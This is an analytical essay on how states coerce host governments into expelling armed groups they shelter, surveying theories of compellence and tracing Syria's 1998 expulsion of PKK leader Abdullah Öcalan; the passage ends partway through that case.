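# Coercing host states into expelling the armed groups they shelter

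## What is a host state, and what is asked of it?

Armed groups often fight one government while keeping their leaders, camps and stores in another country, where the army they are fighting cannot easily follow. The government under attack can send its forces over the border anyway, or it can press the host government to deal with the group itself. *Triadic Coercion* (2018), by the political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili, gave the second approach its name. It involves three parties: the coercer, which makes the threat; the host state, which receives it; and the group, which is the real target. The book's definition, as quoted in English's (2019) review, covers only military threats and strikes. In practice, coercers also use sanctions, money and diplomatic isolation, often together.

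Five confrontations provide most of the evidence on whether such pressure works. In October 1998 Syria, under threat of war from Turkey, expelled Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). In 1970 and 1971 Jordan's army drove out the fighters of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), after several years of Israeli strikes on Jordanian territory in response to Palestinian raids. In the summer of 1982 the PLO left Beirut while the Israeli army surrounded the city. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States pressed Pakistan to act against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and Pakistan moved against some groups but kept sheltering others. Since the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Pakistan has itself pressed Afghanistan's new rulers to act against the Pakistani Taliban, an insurgent group that attacks Pakistan from Afghan soil.

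### What a sanctuary provides

A sanctuary is territory outside the state under attack where a group can live, train and plan in relative safety. That safety distinguishes it from an area of operations, where a group also has people and weapons but lives in fear of a raid (Arsenault and Bacon, *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, 2014). Groups mostly avoid attacking inside their own sanctuary, because the local army would then move against them.

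Armed groups use a safe haven largely for routine work. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, a 2001 RAND study by Byman, Chalk and colleagues, lists the uses: leaders stay alive and in touch with their commanders, fighters rest and train, recruiters work in the open, and units gather before they cross the border. The group can also choose when to cross. In one of the study's examples, Kashmiri militants wait in Pakistan until the weather and local politics are favorable. Havens matter as much for supply. The communists who fought the Greek government from 1946 to 1949 kept field hospitals, depots and training camps across the Yugoslav border, according to a survey of insurgencies in Small Wars Journal. Yugoslavia closed that border in 1949, and the Greek government defeated the communists soon afterwards. The closure was one cause among several, since American aid had also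 been building up the Greek army.

Analysts disagree about how much a haven helps an armed group. Arsenault and Bacon counted at least 39 groups with a haven among the 58 that the United States then listed as foreign terrorist organizations. That count doesn't show that havens make groups strong, because a group's strength may be what attracts a host. A comparison between two groups fighting the same enemy is better evidence. In the struggle against apartheid South Africa, the African National Congress could train and recover in Mozambique while its rival, the Pan-African Congress, had nowhere to go, and Byman and colleagues think this explains part of the difference in how the two fared. Defense Priorities, an American think tank sceptical of long military deployments, lists several writers who call the safe haven a myth. Some sceptics hold that the internet can now replace much of what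 a camp provides, or that a fixed base makes a group easier to attack. Arsenault and Bacon answer that trust and command still require people to meet in person. The sceptics may be right about a small bombing cell, but their argument hardly applies to a force of thousands with heavy weapons, such as the PLO in Lebanon.

### Why the state under attack turns to the host

Fraiman (2010), in *Not in your backyard*, gives the practical reasons for pressing the host state instead of attacking the group directly. The group has no clear address, foreign soldiers don't know the terrain or the people, and entering the host's territory violates its sovereignty. The host's own police and army are already there. Salehyan, in *Transnational Rebels*, makes the same point from the rebels' side. A state's power stops at its border, so its opponents organise beyond it, where the state has trouble seeing what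 they do.

Pressuring the host is still risky. Israel regularly struck Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon for raids that Palestinian groups had launched from their territory, and Byman and colleagues count those strikes among the causes of the wars of 1956 and 1967. Coercers also don't always consider first whether pressure is likely to work. Pearlman and Atzili attribute much of Israel's use of the strategy to habit and conviction inside its military establishment. They describe a cabinet meeting in August 2006, during the war with the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, where the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in stages. When a minister asked whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly answered that this was not his business.

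### Four kinds of host

A host state is any state where an armed group has bases, leaders or fighters, whether or not the government wants them there. Hosts also differ in whether they could remove the group. Fraiman prefers "base state" because "host" suggests a welcome. "Host state" is the older and more familiar term, and is used here without implying a welcome.

Some host states are sponsors, which *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman 2005) describes as states that deliberately help a group, often with arms, money, training or sanctuary. Iran sponsored SAIRI, an exile movement of Iraqi Shi'ite rebels opposed to Saddam Hussein. It pushed them into ruinous operations during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, but backed them only half-heartedly in 1991, when Saddam was at his weakest, because it did not want to give the United States a pretext to stay in the region. Sponsors give support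 according to their own interests, which a coercer can try to change.

A passive host gives the group no support of its own but knowingly lets it raise money, recruit or live undisturbed. Byman cites France, which let Basque separatists from Spain operate with impunity in the 1980s. His definition also includes governments that could have developed the ability to stop a group but chose not to.

Other host governments want to expel the group but cannot. Around 2001, the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan had a haven in Tajikistan because the Tajik government did not control its borders. For many years, Lebanon was too weak to defeat the Palestinian groups on its territory.

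Finally, a government may not know how much support an armed group has in its country. Byman mentions Indonesia, which before 2001 was unaware of the extent of al-Qaeda's support there. He discusses this category only briefly, and it is probably the rarest of the four. Ignorance is also the easiest to fake, so a coercer has reason to present evidence with its demand.

Hosts can move between these kinds. Egypt backed the fedayeen, the Palestinian guerrillas who raided Israel, in the 1950s and reined them in after the 1956 war. A government can also treat two groups in opposite ways. Arsenault and Bacon, in *Eliminating terrorist safe havens*, cite Pakistan, whose army attacked the Pakistani Taliban in the tribal areas along the Afghan border but left the Haqqani network, an Afghan insurgent group, alone in the same districts. They therefore assess a host's will and capability to act against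 each group separately, rather than classifying the country as a whole.

Official labels help little. Byman (2022), in *Understanding, and Misunderstanding, State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, calls the American government's list of state sponsors dated and politicised. Hosts' claims of weakness also deserve suspicion. Fraiman notes that Jordan, a weak state by some accounts, was able to expel the fedayeen once it decided to, and that Pakistan surprised many observers with its offensive against militants in the Swat valley. A host that says it cannot act may instead be unwilling to accept the consequences.

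### Compellence, and why it is thought harder than deterrence

The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) explains that, in his scheme, deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, and compellence is a threat meant to make someone act. Unlike brute force, both leave the decision with the party under threat. A Turkish warning to Syria never to admit the PKK would have been deterrence. Telling Syria to expel the PKK once it was there was compellence. Sending the Turkish army to clear the camps would have been brute force, and Syria could have affected the outcome only through military resistance.

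Demands on a host state are nearly always compellent, since the group is usually settled before anyone complains. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collects four reasons why scholars expect such threats to fail more often than deterrent ones:

- The coercer has to make the first move, and the target may doubt that it will.
- Giving way once may invite the next demand.
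- The target must submit in public, which humiliates it.
- People resist giving up what they have more stubbornly than they pursue gains.

Biddle adds that a compellent threat can work only if it sets a deadline long enough to make compliance possible but short enough to make it necessary. The target must also know exactly what the coercer wants and believe that the pain will stop if it complies. This last condition, assurance, is easy to neglect because the coercer is busy proving that it will strike.

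Expelling an armed group seems harder than most of what states demand of one another. A government can withdraw its troops by giving an order to its own soldiers, but to expel a group it must move people who do not take its orders and who may shoot back. Officials can let a haven form just by looking away, as Arsenault and Bacon observe, but removing one takes money, troops and political capital.

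Compellence has a modest record overall. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, whose review of five studies put the success rate at about 35 per cent. Sechser found full compliance in 87 of 210 threats, or 41.4 per cent. Neither figure proves that compellence is harder than deterrence, because successful deterrence leaves nothing to see and so can't be counted properly. Sechser's cases are also mostly disputes over territory and policy, so his rate is only a loose guide to expulsions. In his data, coercers got their way in 36 per cent of cases when they outspent their targets militarily and in 60 per cent when they spent less. He offers this as a simple comparison without controls, and stronger states may just pick harder fights, but it doesn't support the idea that a big enough army ensures success.

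### The ladder of demands

"Do something about them" can mean very different things. In roughly rising order of cost to the host, a coercer can ask it to:

1. Stop the attacks. The group stays, and the host keeps it away from the border. Egypt did this along the Gaza Strip after 1956.
2. Close the camps. The group loses its training grounds and depots, though its leaders may keep their houses in the capital.
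3. Expel the group. Leaders and fighters leave the country, normally for another host.
4. Extradite its members. The host hands people over for trial, as the United States demanded of the Taliban over Osama bin Laden in 2001, and can no longer claim that its guests left of their own accord.
5. Accept monitoring. Outsiders check, on the host's own soil and with no obvious end date, that it is keeping its word.

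The order is not strict. A host may find it easier to extradite one unpopular leader than to expel ten thousand fighters, and it may accept limited monitoring, such as a hotline between the two armies, long before it closes a camp.

The specific demand matters because the same outcome can satisfy one demand and fail another. A host that quiets its border and leaves the camps open has met the first demand but not the third. Comparing cases without noting the demand therefore overstates the success of coercers who asked for little. It also lets a coercer that demanded expulsion settle for quiet and claim success. Quiet is the hardest result to interpret, because the host may have acted or the group may be waiting for the snow to melt before attacking again.

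### Three tests of success

Three questions apply to every case, and a good answer to one does not carry over to the next.

Often only part of the group leaves. The leader may go without the fighters, or one faction without another. Sechser's coding allows for this, with separate values for full, partial and no compliance.

A host state may expel a group after a threat without doing so because of the threat. In 1979 Iran refused an American demand to release the hostages from the embassy in Tehran. It released them in 1981, but Sechser does not count that as a success because the American threat of force had faded by then. He also distinguishes compliance from compulsion, in which the coercer takes what it demanded, as the American-led coalition did when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. The PLO's departure from Beirut in 1982 is hard to classify because it was close to compulsion.

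The most common difficulty in judging whether coercion worked is that the host may have had its own reasons to act. Saudi Arabia tightened its controls on support for al-Qaeda under heavy American pressure after September 2001, but according to Byman, it increased its efforts far more sharply after May 2003, when attacks on residential compounds inside the kingdom killed 34 people. American pressure was present throughout, but the attacks at home were new. Evidence that helps to separate such causes includes the timing of the host's decision, how it responded to earlier threats, and what its leaders told each other in private.

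An expulsion has to last. There is no natural cut-off for how long, but a group that is back within a year or two has hardly been expelled. Two kinds of failure can look alike to the coercing state. In one, the host breaks its word and lets the group return. In the other, called displacement, the host keeps its word but the group sets up with a new host and goes on fighting. After 1998 Turkey could hold Syria to its promises and still face PKK camps in the mountains of northern Iraq.

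## When should a host state be expected to give in?

Some host states expel a group after a few weeks of threats, while others absorb years of air strikes and do nothing. Writers on coercion attribute the difference to the coercer's power, the condition of the host's government, what the host would lose by complying, or whether the two sides can trust each other to keep a bargain. These explanations overlap but lead to different advice.

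### Power and credible threats

The simplest view is that a host gives in when it believes the coercer will strike and expects the strike to hurt more than compliance. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the dominant way of explaining coercion but considers it badly incomplete. This view implies that a coercer should prefer a weak host, which is less able to retaliate.

The hard part for the coercer is making its threat believable. In the standard account, which Sobelman (2023) takes from Schelling in *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations*, the coercer does this by committing itself so openly that it could not easily back down. But states choose coercion because they would rather avoid a war, and the host knows this.

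Egypt's border with Israel is good evidence for the power view. Israel won a decisive campaign in the Sinai in 1956, and *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, a paper from the Israeli think tank INSS, credits that victory for the long quiet that followed. But the paper also notes that deterrence against Egypt held only very briefly after Israel won a bigger victory in 1967.

The American record also seems to count against the view that threats succeed when the state making them is much stronger. Pauly cites three counts of American threats, which put the success rate at 18, 29 and 31 per cent, although few targets could match American forces. But the most frightened governments may plausibly give way before anyone threatens them, leaving mostly stubborn ones in the counts, so low success rates alone can't refute the view.

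### Whether the host is able to act

Pearlman and Atzili draw the opposite conclusion about weak hosts. They hold that military pressure can work only on a regime with some minimum of strength, however powerful the coercer is. By strength they mean cohesion and capacity. A cohesive government is united enough to put the danger of foreign strikes ahead of its internal rivalries. A capable one has the police, soldiers and officials to carry out a decision, and enough authority at home to survive an unpopular one. In their theory, a strong regime may still refuse.

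From 1949, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-held territory, at first alone and later in groups, and sometimes attacked soldiers or civilians. Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. In the early 1950s this retaliation achieved nothing, either under King Farouk or under the Free Officers, the soldiers who overthrew him. Pearlman and Atzili argue that both governments wanted to prevent the attacks but lacked the necessary policing power and authority in the Gaza Strip. After the Suez War of 1956, Gamal Abdel Nasser's political victory and domestic reforms made the regime much stronger, and its measures along the border then prevented attacks from Egyptian territory.

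This case is hard to interpret because 1956 changed two things at once. As Pearlman and Atzili acknowledge, the war also showed Nasser that he could not beat Israel, which gave him more reason to stop the raids. Fraiman offers a third reading, in which Egypt was a sponsor withdrawing its support. Fraiman's account and Pearlman and Atzili's could be true of different years, since Pearlman and Atzili are writing about the early 1950s and Fraiman doesn't date the support precisely. Otherwise they disagree about what the Egyptian government wanted, and its internal records might show who is right.

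Syria provides a second comparison over time. It went through successive coups and short-lived governments in the 1950s, and the Baath Party, which seized power in 1963, was divided. In *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili's "Triadic Coercion"*, Pearlman (2019) describes how competing Baath leaders with weak institutions gave Palestinian guerrillas unprecedented support, access and autonomy. The guerrillas stepped up their attacks, and Israel struck Syria hard, demanding that it "take responsibility" for the border. Pearlman argues that the strikes failed because of the same divisions that had let the guerrillas in. In the 1970s Syria had a stable regime under Hafez al-Assad, and Israeli threats then worked as intended, according to Atzili in *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah*.

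Syria had also changed in other ways. It had lost the Golan Heights to Israel in 1967, and a secure ruler may want different things from a politician competing for power. Still, coups and open factional splits were visible in Syria before the strikes failed, which counters the common suspicion that analysts can judge a regime's strength only after it has acted. That suspicion is harder to dismiss for hosts such as Jordan, which some observers called weak until it acted.

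Sobelman looks for the host's ability in its relation to the group, not in the regime alone. In the strategy he calls triangular coercion, a coercer that can't directly hurt a resilient target finds a third party that has leverage over the target because the target is vulnerable to it. The coercer then threatens the third party until its interests clash with the target's. In 2017, for example, American officials had little direct leverage over North Korea, so they pressed China, which they believed had tremendous economic influence over it.

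Sobelman illustrates the model with two successes and a failure. Nazi Germany manipulated Britain and France into coercing Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the Soviet Union forced the United States to coerce Israel in 1973. In the 1990s, Israel failed to make Lebanon rein in Hezbollah. The final target in both successes was a government, so they are only a loose guide to armed groups. But the model suggests that the size of the group matters. A weak government may have plenty of leverage over forty exiles who depend on it for passports and housing, but almost none over a militia with its own income and followers.

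### Why coercers strike hosts that cannot comply

Even if strikes on weak regimes fail, Israel has long used them. Pearlman and Atzili attribute this to habit and conviction, which they call strategic culture. According to Atzili, Israel began using such strikes by trial and error. By the mid-1990s it faced more threats from armed groups than from armies, and deterring the groups directly seldom worked. Striking the host state turned the problem back into a contest between states, which Israel was confident of winning.

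The strategy then became an article of faith in the defence establishment, for which Atzili gives four reasons. Commanders came to assume that any show of force produces deterrence. They treated different enemies as alike, even when their own intelligence pointed to differences. They tried to influence the enemy's "consciousness" more than his calculations. And they cared more about who deserved punishment than about who could stop the attacks.

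Pearlman and Atzili's most detailed example is the 2006 war in Lebanon. They describe a reported secret message from Nabih Berri, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament, who promised that his Amal movement, a Shi'ite rival of Hezbollah, would stay neutral if Israel left it alone. Israel attacked Amal anyway. They also compare Israeli deaths before and during the war, a calculation they could not find any Israeli official making. Hezbollah had killed about four Israelis a year since Israel left Lebanon in 2000, and 165 Israelis died in the war, roughly forty years of deaths at the earlier rate. They concede that the rate might not have stayed the same.

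Cultural explanations are hard to test, because a critic can blame almost any failed policy on habit. Culture also wasn't the only influence on Israel in 2006. The United States wanted to protect Lebanon's prime minister, Fouad Siniora, and its pressure kept Israel from officially making the Lebanese state its main target, although Atzili thinks the army did much the same without calling it that. If he and Pearlman are right, however, states often threaten hosts that can't comply, so a low overall success rate is poor evidence about how well pressure works on hosts that can.

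### What the host would lose

A host that is able to act may still not want to. In her doctoral thesis, Fraiman (2014) argues that its decision depends on how much it would lose by complying, both abroad and at home.

The group's raids can help or hurt the host's foreign policy. A host that shares the group's enemy loses an easy way to harm that enemy when it expels the group. Rebels can be useful to a host even if they have no chance of winning and dislike their host. In the formal model of *State Support for Rebels and Interstate Bargaining* (2022), a government backs such rebels because its rival must spend resources on fighting them, which gives the government leverage in its other disputes with that rival.

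Acting against the group can start a long political or military fight at home. Fraiman's 2010 article, an early version of the theory, suggests estimating how damaging this fight would be by finding out whether the group wants to take over the host state or only to live there, how strong it is compared with the army, and whether its strength comes from local or foreign sources. It also matters whether the local population regards the group as its own, because an army that attacks a popular movement ends up fighting part of its own public. *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War* adds that the government also has to pay for enforcing any agreement it makes, by monitoring and punishing people on its own territory. If they break the agreement anyway, audiences at home and abroad may doubt the government's promises.

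Fraiman tests her theory on three cases: Israel and the fedayeen in Jordan, Turkey and the PKK in Syria, and Turkey and the PKK in Iraqi Kurdistan. She uses a structured, focused comparison, asking the same questions of each case. Her evidence comes from archives, histories, press reports, and interviews with current and former policymakers, soldiers, journalists and analysts. She finds strong support for the theory both within each case and across the three.

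Two of the cases have the same coercer and the same group, which makes the hosts easier to compare, and following each case over many years shows when a host changed its answer. But three cases can't show how often the theory holds. What a host stands to lose by giving in is also hard to observe separately from the decision it is supposed to explain. An analyst who already knows that a host gave in can usually find reasons why it had little to lose, unless documents or interviews show what its leaders feared at the time.

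Fraiman also warns coercers not to assume that the host shares their sense of urgency. In December 2009 a man who had received guidance from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen tried to destroy an airliner, and the American government told Yemen to take ownership of the problem. Fraiman argues that the danger to Americans was a poor measure of how urgent the problem was for Yemen's rulers, who had to consider whether the branch threatened them and what their own population thought of it.

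### Whether the bargain will hold

A host that is able to act, and would rather comply than suffer the threatened harm, may still end up fighting the state that threatens it. Schultz gives one reason in *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* (International Organization, 2010). Because military action is costly, there is generally some compromise that both governments prefer to conflict. But a state that supports rebels can change its policy on its own and in secret, so it is tempted to promise to end the support, collect whatever it gets in return, and carry on. The other government knows this and discounts the promise.

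Schultz's formal model shows that conflict can follow even when a better deal exists. If attacks rise after an agreement, the coercer may not know whether the host cheated or the group found a new route. A coercer that retaliates every time will punish some honest hosts, but never retaliating invites cheating.

He then applied the argument to evidence on rebel support and conflicts between states. Rebel support was associated with a substantially higher risk of military disputes, deadlier disputes, and repeated violence. Agreements to limit the support were unlikely to reduce violence between the two states unless they came with monitoring, concessions by the state the rebels were fighting, or both. These associations may not be causal. Governments that dislike each other may be more willing both to back rebels and to fight, and governments that accept monitors may have already decided to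 stop their support. The finding about agreements is still useful because it covers what happened after a host made a promise, not only whether it made one.

The host, in turn, needs assurance that the coercer will end the threat if the host complies. Pauly counted threats and such assurances in American national security strategies since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times more threats than assurances.

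Neglect of assurance is only part of the difficulty, in his view, because coercers also face an assurance dilemma. What they do to make the threat more credible, such as moving troops or promising their own public revenge, also makes it harder to believe that they will hold back once the host complies. He describes three particular fears that a target may have, and a remedy for each:

- The coercer has several demands, and meeting one of them may not stop the punishment. It can attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that partial compliance brings partial relief.
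- Another government, or a faction in the coercer's own capital, may punish the target anyway. The coercer can show that it controls these spoilers.
- Compliance may reveal past misdeeds and invite new threats. The coercer can first show the target how much it already knows.

All three fit host states well. A host that hands over a list of camps, for instance, has admitted that the camps existed. Pauly's own cases, however, are the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He thinks lessons from such high stakes should carry over to lesser disputes, but he does not test them on armed groups. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a dissertation based on over 124,000 archival documents about American presidents' threats since 1970, casts doubt on theories about assurances as well as theories about costly signals. It does support one of Pauly's suspicions, since beyond some point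 costlier signals went with a lower chance that the target gave in.

### The shared logic in one inequality

None of these writers uses the formula below. It is a simplification, offered here only to set their arguments side by side. A host that is able to act complies when

**D + F − B < (p − q)L**

D is the host's domestic loss from acting against the group, F is its foreign policy loss, and B is any inducement the coercer offers. L is the threatened harm, which comes with probability p if the host refuses and q even if it complies. All of these are the host's estimates, which may differ greatly from the coercer's.

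The formula follows from comparing two expected losses. If the host refuses, it expects to lose pL. If it complies, it incurs D + F, receives B, and still expects to lose qL. Complying is better when D + F − B + qL < pL, which rearranges to D + F − B < (p − q)L.

In an invented example, L is 100, p is 0.6, q is 0.1, D + F is 30 and B is 5. Compliance sets the host back 30 − 5 = 25 but reduces its expected harm by (0.6 − 0.1) × 100 = 50, so the host complies. If q rises to 0.4 because the host comes to suspect that the coercer will strike anyway, compliance reduces expected harm by only (0.6 − 0.4) × 100 = 20. The host then refuses, even though the threat is exactly as severe and credible as before.

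The coercer could still win by threatening harm above 125 or by offering an inducement above 10. Adding troops may not help, which is Pauly's dilemma. If they raise p from 0.6 to 0.9 but also raise q from 0.4 to 0.7, the gap remains 0.2 and the host still refuses.

Strikes that weaken the regime raise the other side of the inequality, the balance of costs. Suppose that in the first example D is 20 and F is 10, and that strikes then discredit the government and divide the army, so that D, the cost of fighting the group, rises to 50. The balance of costs rises to 50 + 10 − 5 = 55, which exceeds the 50 of avoidable harm, so a host that would have complied under threat alone refuses. The strikes may also convince the host that the coercer is serious, but p would have to rise above 0.65 for the host to comply. Damage already done doesn't enter the calculation, since compliance can't undo it, and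 a coercer can no longer threaten to bomb power stations it has already destroyed.

In Schultz's model, the host can also pretend to comply. In the first example, the host expects to lose 60 if it refuses and 30 − 5 + 10 = 35 if it complies. Suppose it can instead make a few showy arrests, at a loss of 5, and collect the inducement of 5, with a 0.3 chance of getting caught and struck. Its expected loss from pretending is then 30, so pretending is its best choice. If better monitoring raises the chance of getting caught to 0.4, that loss rises to 40 and the host complies. A concession can also make the host comply. If the coercer settles the quarrel that made the group useful and F falls by 10, the host loses only 25 by complying, which is better than pretending even if the chance of getting caught is still 0.3.

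The formula fits Pearlman and Atzili's argument least well, because it assumes that someone weighs the costs for the state as a whole. In a divided regime like Syria's in the 1960s, a politician who backed the guerrillas could keep the political benefit while the whole country bore the Israeli strikes, so raising L might not change his choice much. Where the government has no police or soldiers able to reach the group, it cannot expel the group however high L is.

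### Where the explanations predict different outcomes

The theories disagree most sharply about cases where a powerful state coerces a weak, divided host. The power view predicts that harsher strikes will eventually bring compliance. Pearlman and Atzili predict that coercion will fail at any level of force and may make the situation worse. Fraiman's theory predicts neither outcome in advance, since a government that observers call weak may act if the group has become a danger to it.

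When a strong host uses the group against the coercer, Pearlman and Atzili's theory allows that coercion could succeed, because the regime is strong enough to act. Fraiman would expect the host to hold out until the threat grows very large or the group is no longer useful to it abroad. Schultz would expect the host to make an early promise and then support the group in secret. Telling these predictions apart requires looking at what the host did after its first promise, as with Syria's promises to Turkey before 1998.

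Theories that rely on a regime's overall strength have trouble explaining why a host expels one group it shelters but not another, because that strength is the same in both cases. Differences in what the host would lose by complying can explain cases such as Pakistan's different treatment of the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network. Sobelman's leverage can also explain them if one group depended on the state more than the other.

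Finally, the group may begin to threaten the host at home. D in the inequality can then become negative, because leaving the group alone is now more dangerous than acting against it, and the host may act without any foreign threat.

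## Why did Syria expel Öcalan in 1998 after breaking earlier promises?

The PKK gave the Syrian government no domestic reason of that kind to act. Abdullah Öcalan founded the group in 1978 to win an independent Kurdish state and moved to Syria in May 1979. Hundreds of his followers joined him after Turkey's military coup of September 1980. Gökcan (2018), in *Türkiye-Suriye İlişkilerinde Bir Kırılma Noktası*, a Turkish-language history of the crisis, reports that Öcalan promised not to stir up Syria's own Kurds against the government. For nineteen years he ran the PKK from Damascus and from Lebanon's Bekaa valley, which Syrian troops controlled. Turkey protested, made threats and signed agreements with Syria, but Öcalan stayed. He left in October 1998, about a week after Turkey threatened war.

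### What Syria gained from the PKK

Syria's main quarrel with Turkey was over water. Turkey controls the sources of the Euphrates and the Tigris, and in the early 1980s it began the Southeast Anatolia Project, a vast programme of dams, irrigation and power stations. According to Roberts (1999), *Turkey Looking Southeast*, Turkey guaranteed Syria 500 cubic metres a second from the Euphrates, about half of what had crossed the border before the dams. Syria wanted 700. According to Harnisch and Kirchner, *Neoclassical Realism and State-Sponsorship of Terrorism*, the shortfall worried President Hafez al-Assad because Syria's oil revenues had fallen in the late 1970s, which made farming more important to the economy and rural Sunni Muslims more important to his rule.

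Syrian leaders also believed that Turkey was quietly backing the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement whose uprising Assad's army crushed in the city of Hama in 1982, and Assad wanted this to stop. When Turkey's foreign minister complained about the PKK in Damascus in March 1983, his Syrian counterpart denied the charge and accused Turkey of sheltering the Brotherhood's leaders. Syria could not stop the dams or seize those leaders by force, but sheltering Öcalan gave it a way to hurt Turkey and something to trade.

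Supporting the PKK was also a way for Syria to punish Turkey over Hatay, a province that France let pass to Turkey in 1939 and whose loss Syria had never accepted. According to *Turkish-Syrian Relations* (Makovsky and Eisenstadt, 1998), Syria directed a PKK attack in northern Iraq in 1995 to derail a peace agreement between Iraqi Kurdish parties. Syria also let its own Kurds join the PKK, which turned their nationalism against Turkey.

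Assad's government limited the risk of retaliation by denying that it supported the PKK. According to Harnisch and Kirchner, Syrian intelligence gave PKK members Arab identity cards, while Palestinian groups friendly to Syria trained them and covered their expenses. Syria withheld shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, apparently because it feared how Turkey would respond if the PKK used them. Meanwhile, the war in Turkey killed more than 30,000 people between 1984 and 1998, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Kurdish Question in Turkish Politics* (2001).

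### The promises of 1987, 1992 and 1993

Syria first promised to cooperate with Turkey in March 1985, when it signed a border security protocol that it did not honour for long. The more important agreement came in July 1987, when Turkey's prime minister, Turgut Özal, visited Damascus and the two governments signed protocols on security and economic cooperation. In the security protocol, each government undertook to prevent attacks on the other from its soil and to extradite people who had taken part in them. In the economic protocol, Turkey promised Syria an average of more than 500 cubic metres of Euphrates water a second.

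During the visit the Syrians insisted that Öcalan was not in Damascus, which was true for a few days because they had sent him to the Bekaa. Afterwards, according to Harnisch and Kirchner, Syria told the PKK to enter Turkey from Iraq or Iran instead of crossing the Syrian-Turkish border. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, finds that Turkey kept to the promised water flow with rare exceptions. Syria thus received the water while still sheltering the PKK, much as Schultz's model of secret support for rebels would predict. Özal threatened in October 1989 to stop guaranteeing the water, but Syria's policy did not change.

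In April 1992 Syria agreed to treat the PKK as a banned organisation. Turkey's interior minister, İsmet Sezgin, said he no longer believed Syria would support the group. Syria then announced, with much publicity, that it was closing a PKK camp in the Bekaa. Makovsky and Eisenstadt report that a few months later aerial photographs showed the camp had only moved to another part of the valley.

In November 1993 a Syrian minister went further and called the PKK a terrorist organisation, adding that he had Assad's approval. The chief Turkish negotiator claimed that Syria would extradite Öcalan if it caught him. But in February 1994 Syrian officials repeated that he was not in the country and asked Turkey for a concrete step on water. Turkey refused to take one until Syria had cut all ties with the PKK, which Syria did not do.

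Syria's support seemed to ebb after each agreement and then returned. Syria could easily promise to forbid Öcalan and the camps, partly because it denied that they were there and so did not have to produce them. Turkey also had few ways to check whether Syria was complying. The Washington Institute considers monitoring the most innovative part of the 1998 agreement, which suggests that the earlier deals had rested mostly on Syria's word.

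On 23 January 1996 Turkey sent a formal note demanding that Syria end its support and extradite Öcalan, and reserved the right to act in self-defence. Syria again replied that he was not there.

### From threat to departure

Turkey was still trying diplomacy as late as July 1998. It had sent a senior diplomat to Damascus in February, and in July it gave Syria's deputy foreign minister ten principles for good relations, including respect for existing borders and cooperation against terrorism. Syria did nothing concrete in response. In April, Turkish troops and Iraqi Kurdish fighters had captured Şemdin Sakık, a senior PKK commander, who testified that the PKK's orders to fight or cease fire came from its leader in Damascus. In mid-September General Atilla Ateş, the commander of Turkey's land forces, named Syria in a speech in Hatay and said Turkey's patience had run out.

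Much of what is known about the Syrian side of the crisis comes from the papers of Abdulhalim Khaddam, then Syria's vice president. He took them to Paris in 2005, shortly before he broke with Assad's son and successor, Bashar. Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan’s high-profile exit from Syria* quotes them at length. They are one participant's account, and Khaddam had reason to present himself as humane and the decision as unavoidable. They are most useful for the order of events and for what Syria's leaders feared.

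Turkey's chief of staff, General Hüseyin Kıvrıkoğlu, accused Syria of waging "undeclared war". The Washington Institute dates the remark to late September, while Gökcan places it at a reception on the evening of 1 October. Turkey reportedly sent 10,000 more troops to the border around this time, but the report was never confirmed.

On 1 October President Süleyman Demirel told the Turkish parliament that the country's patience was about to run out. Khaddam was with Assad in Latakia that day when an aide brought in a statement from Demirel threatening military action if Syria did not hand Öcalan over. The two men concluded that Turkey was acting with Israel and the United States to force Syria into a peace settlement with Israel. Khaddam wanted to start campaigning for Arab and international support at once, but Assad preferred to wait because he did not want to seem to be giving in.

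The Syrian foreign ministry soon summoned the Turkish ambassador and gave him a statement calling for dialogue. He replied that Syria should hand Öcalan over or throw him out, and "Turkey will take it from there". He also listed, with dates, foreign visitors who had met Öcalan in Damascus since July, among them a British lord and a delegation of Italian communists. Pauly advises coercers to show a target how much they already know, as the ambassador did with his list. Syria could still publicly deny that Öcalan was there but could hardly expect Turkey to believe it.

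Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, arrived in Damascus on 4 October to mediate. Assad denied, even to Mubarak, giving the PKK any help. They agreed that Mubarak would warn Turkey that an attack would unite the Arab countries against it, and he left for Ankara.

On the evening of 5 October Syria's foreign minister, Farouk al-Sharaa, visited Khaddam to discuss the crisis. Khaddam thought they should ask Öcalan to leave. Syria might risk war for its own central causes, he wrote, but "running war risks for Öcalan's sake or anybody's sake made no sense". They arranged with General Adnan Badr al-Hassan, the head of Syria's Political Security Directorate, to see Öcalan the next day. On 5 and 6 October the American and British embassies delivered statements warning Syria that the matter was serious. Khaddam thought the American statement sided fully with Turkey and the British one was more objective.

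Mubarak returned on 6 October and told Assad that the Turks would not back down. Demirel had said that Syria must take some step that would let the mobilised Turkish army stand down. He proposed that Syria publicly condemn terrorism and the PKK, and that security officials and then foreign ministers meet. Assad refused to issue the statement but agreed to send Sharaa to Cairo, where a journalist would ask about the PKK and Sharaa would answer that Syria was ready to address Turkey's security concerns.

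The Washington Institute thinks Mubarak probably helped convince Assad that the Turks were serious. He may have done so on his first visit, but according to Khaddam's dates, the Syrians had already arranged to tell Öcalan to leave when Mubarak returned from Ankara.

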